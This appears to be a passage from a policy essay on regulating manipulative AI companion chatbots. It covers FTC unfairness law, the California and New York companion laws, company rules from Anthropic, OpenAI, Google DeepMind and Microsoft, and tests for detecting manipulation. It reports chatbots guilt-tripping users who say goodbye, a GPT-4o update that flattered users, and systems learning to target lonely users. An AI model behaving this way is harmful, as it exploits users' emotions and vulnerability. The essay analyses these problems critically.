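Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and it applies to AI even though it doesn't mention it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. When a company targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. For example, an eight-year-old might believe that a chatbot will cry when they log off, though a reasonable adult probably wouldn't.

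The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. If an app pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, a regulator could therefore add up the short delays across millions of conversations. But emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough to make a practice unfair, which excludes most of what is wrong with a guilt trip. A user can also avoid further pleading by closing the app, unless dependence has made that unreasonably hard.

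The law works better against practices that cost people money, as in the case over Amazon Prime's cancellation pages. A separate federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. It would apply to a companion app that made its subscription hard to cancel, but not to one whose character made the user feel too guilty to cancel.

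In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies with companion-like chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.ai, to explain how they test for effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The question about money is more useful for identifying adaptive manipulation, because the answer would reveal what the companies reward.

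### State laws on companion chatbots

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's took effect that November and California's in January 2026.

| | California (SB 243, as enacted) | New York (General Business Law, Article 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is an AI | If a reasonable person could take it for a human | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day |
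| Reminders during long use | Every three hours for users known to be minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for everyone |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting it and referring people to crisis services |
| Manipulative design | No general rule | No general rule |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

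Both are mainly laws on disclosure and crisis response. An earlier version of California's bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep AI companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Lawmakers removed that requirement before they passed the bill.

The main objection to disclosure, raised by Luria, is that nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI. Reminders can also come too late. The chatbots in the farewell audit started pleading after four messages, and a reminder after three hours can't help someone who says goodbye after ten minutes. Reminders may do more for a young child, or for someone who has spent the night discussing a supposedly world-changing formula with a chatbot that claims to be conscious. The DISARM experiment suggests that lawmakers would do better to require disclosure of what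 a system is trying to achieve, but no study has directly compared the two kinds of notice.

Bills that regulate the design itself draw the opposite complaint, that they are too broad. California's legislature also passed AB 1064 in 2025. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as putting validation of a child's beliefs above the facts or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. His worry was reasonable, because almost any language model can be coaxed into flattery, and a rule about what a model is capable of would cover a homework helper as well as a chatbot that plays a jealous girlfriend. A rule about what the model does regularly, or what its developer trained it to do, would be narrower.

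Companies also complain that they would have to follow different rules in different states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that cited this problem and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though its plan for a national law would leave state protections for children in place. The complaint is weak against the two laws above, because an app can satisfy both states' rules on reminders by showing every user a notice that includes a suggestion to take a break. It would be stronger if many states prohibited "manipulation" and each defined it differently, as philosophers do. The European Commission makes a similar argument for regulation, since its proposal would replace 27 national versions of the same directive.

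### The rules AI companies set themselves

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training the model, has a rule against manipulation. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a caring, trusted friend is, and to encourage people to rely on it only when they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

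Businesses that build products on Claude can give it a different name and personality, but Anthropic doesn't allow them to turn it against their users, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. A company that runs a companion app may not instruct Claude to guilt people into staying. It is less clear what Claude should do if a user asks for a clingy character and enjoys the drama.

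OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Since October 2025 it has also prohibited models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. But a written rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users indiscriminately.

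In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. An AI companion that keeps lonely people up at night could fall far below this threshold. The threshold depends on how effectively a model can manipulate people, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules mostly concern which tactics a model uses. A model that uses manipulative tactics more often is not necessarily more effective at manipulating people, as Google DeepMind's own experiments showed, so neither kind of rule can replace the other.

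Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. Accepting shutdown is good for other reasons, but it offers little protection against a companion AI that pleads with its user, because the AI can accept being switched off and still make the user feel terrible about it.

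None of these documents binds the many app companies that adapt other developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Companies can also change their rules whenever they like, and outsiders have no right to inspect the training data or rewards that would show whether a company follows its rules.

### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A few tests recur in these laws and company rules. One is the disclosure test, under which influence is suspect if it depends on the person not knowing about it. Anthropic's warning sign is a version of this test.

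Researchers can apply the test by explaining a system's aim and tactics to a random half of its users, as in the DISARM experiment, where 22 percent of the chatbot's influence remained. The test doesn't specify how much should remain. A warning can also reduce trust in good advice, so researchers should give people the same kind of notice about an honest chatbot and measure how much influence that chatbot loses.

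Some harmless influence would fail a test that requires it to keep working once the person knows about it. A surprise party works only if the guest doesn't know about it, and an actor's performance may suffer from a running commentary on technique. A joke that takes someone's mind off a cigarette may stop working if the app telling it announces that it is trying to distract them.

Like the hidden-influence definition of manipulation, the test misses pressure that users are aware of. A user may know that an AI companion's pleading keeps people online and still find it hard to leave. A company can also pass the test by disclosing everything in a document that nobody reads, unless the test measures what users have understood.

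### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

Researchers could also use here the questions that would measure regret in a field trial, asking them before people start using the app and again after a break from it. It is hard to condemn a guilt-inducing message that someone approved in advance and still approves of afterwards.

People may reject influence that was fair. Someone who learns from an accurate summary that they drank on 24 of the last 30 days may hate the app for it, and a gambler who reaches a spending limit they set may be furious at the time. Waiting helps, since anger often fades. People may also object to the result rather than the method, as when a voter regrets being convinced by a sound argument.

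The test's main weakness is that the system can change the person doing the judging, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Asking in advance avoids that problem but leaves the decision to someone who doesn't yet know what the experience is like. People who already depend on a companion may also never take the break that the test requires.

### Is leaving as easy as joining?

Outsiders can apply this test better than any other. They can open accounts, count the steps and time it takes to join and to leave, and record how many people give up partway. EDRi (2026) wants the law to treat an interface as deceptive by design if refusing, withdrawing or leaving is harder than accepting, and to take into account difficulty that builds up over several steps. This would address designs like Amazon's, in which each page looked tolerable by itself.

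Research on websites has identified exceptions to the test, such as irreversible deletion. The test can also wrongly flag crisis support. If a user writes about suicide and then says goodbye, a responsible chatbot should offer a crisis number and perhaps ask whether the person is safe, even though it asked no such question when they signed up.

The bigger problem with counting clicks is that companion apps pass the test easily, because anyone can close the app with one swipe. Users find it hard to leave because they feel guilty and would lose a year of shared memories that they can't take to another service, and counting clicks measures neither. A regulator could measure how many users say goodbye and then stay, but this would also count people who stayed because they remembered another question.

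### Does the system gain when the user loses?

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative and addictive designs. If so, it makes sense to look for cases where a company's interests diverge from those of its users. This requires the company's reward and revenue figures, and a measure of how users are doing that the company doesn't itself use as a reward.

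An overall correlation between engagement and wellbeing can mislead, because the two will rise together if most conversations are pleasant. Auditors should look at the minority of cases in which they conflict, such as when a user has said that they need to sleep. A system that regularly puts engagement first in those cases has a problem, however well it does in the others.

A conflict of interest does not by itself prove manipulation. Dentists earn more when their patients have bad teeth, but most still recommend brushing. Nearly every subscription service gains when a customer forgets to cancel. A regulator that treated such an incentive as proof would find manipulation in most of the economy.

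The test also misses manipulation from which nobody profits. In the farewell experiment, claims of neglect made people much more inclined to quit, so an app that keeps making such claims may be hurting both its users and its own business. The test misses paternalism too. The guilt-inducing walking app gets its reward when the user walks, and the user's health improves, so both sides appear to gain unless someone measures the user's distress.

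### Does it single out the vulnerable?

This test comes closest to what separates adaptive systems from a website that pressures everyone in the same way. An auditor would compare the messages that a system sends to people in different states. Suppose an AI companion pleads with users to stay in 10 percent of goodbyes when they seem content and 30 percent when they seem lonely. The auditor would then check whether the difference remains after allowing for age, length of use and the character the user chose. Without the system's logs, the auditor would need many test accounts, as with personalized friction.

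The same pattern appears in systems designed to help, such as the stop-smoking app that sends a prompt when its user reports high stress. A rule against treating vulnerable people differently would prohibit that prompt, so an auditor has to look at what the system sends and who benefits.

A system that treats everyone the same can still hurt some people far more than others. If an app pleads with every user to stay, a lonely user may stay for another hour while a contented one ignores it. Auditors should therefore compare how the messages affect different users, as well as how often the system sends them to each.

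Both comparisons require information about who is vulnerable, which people may not want a company to collect. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit personalized pricing that is reasonably likely to harm vulnerable people only when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that they are vulnerable, and would not oblige traders to process extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also gives companies a reason not to find out who is vulnerable. A learning system doesn't need a field labeled "lonely" to treat lonely people differently. It can learn that users who write long messages at two in the morning tend to stay when it begs them to, without anyone at the company looking at what those users have in common. EDRi wants companies to have to prove that their systems are fair, which would at least give them a reason to look for such patterns.
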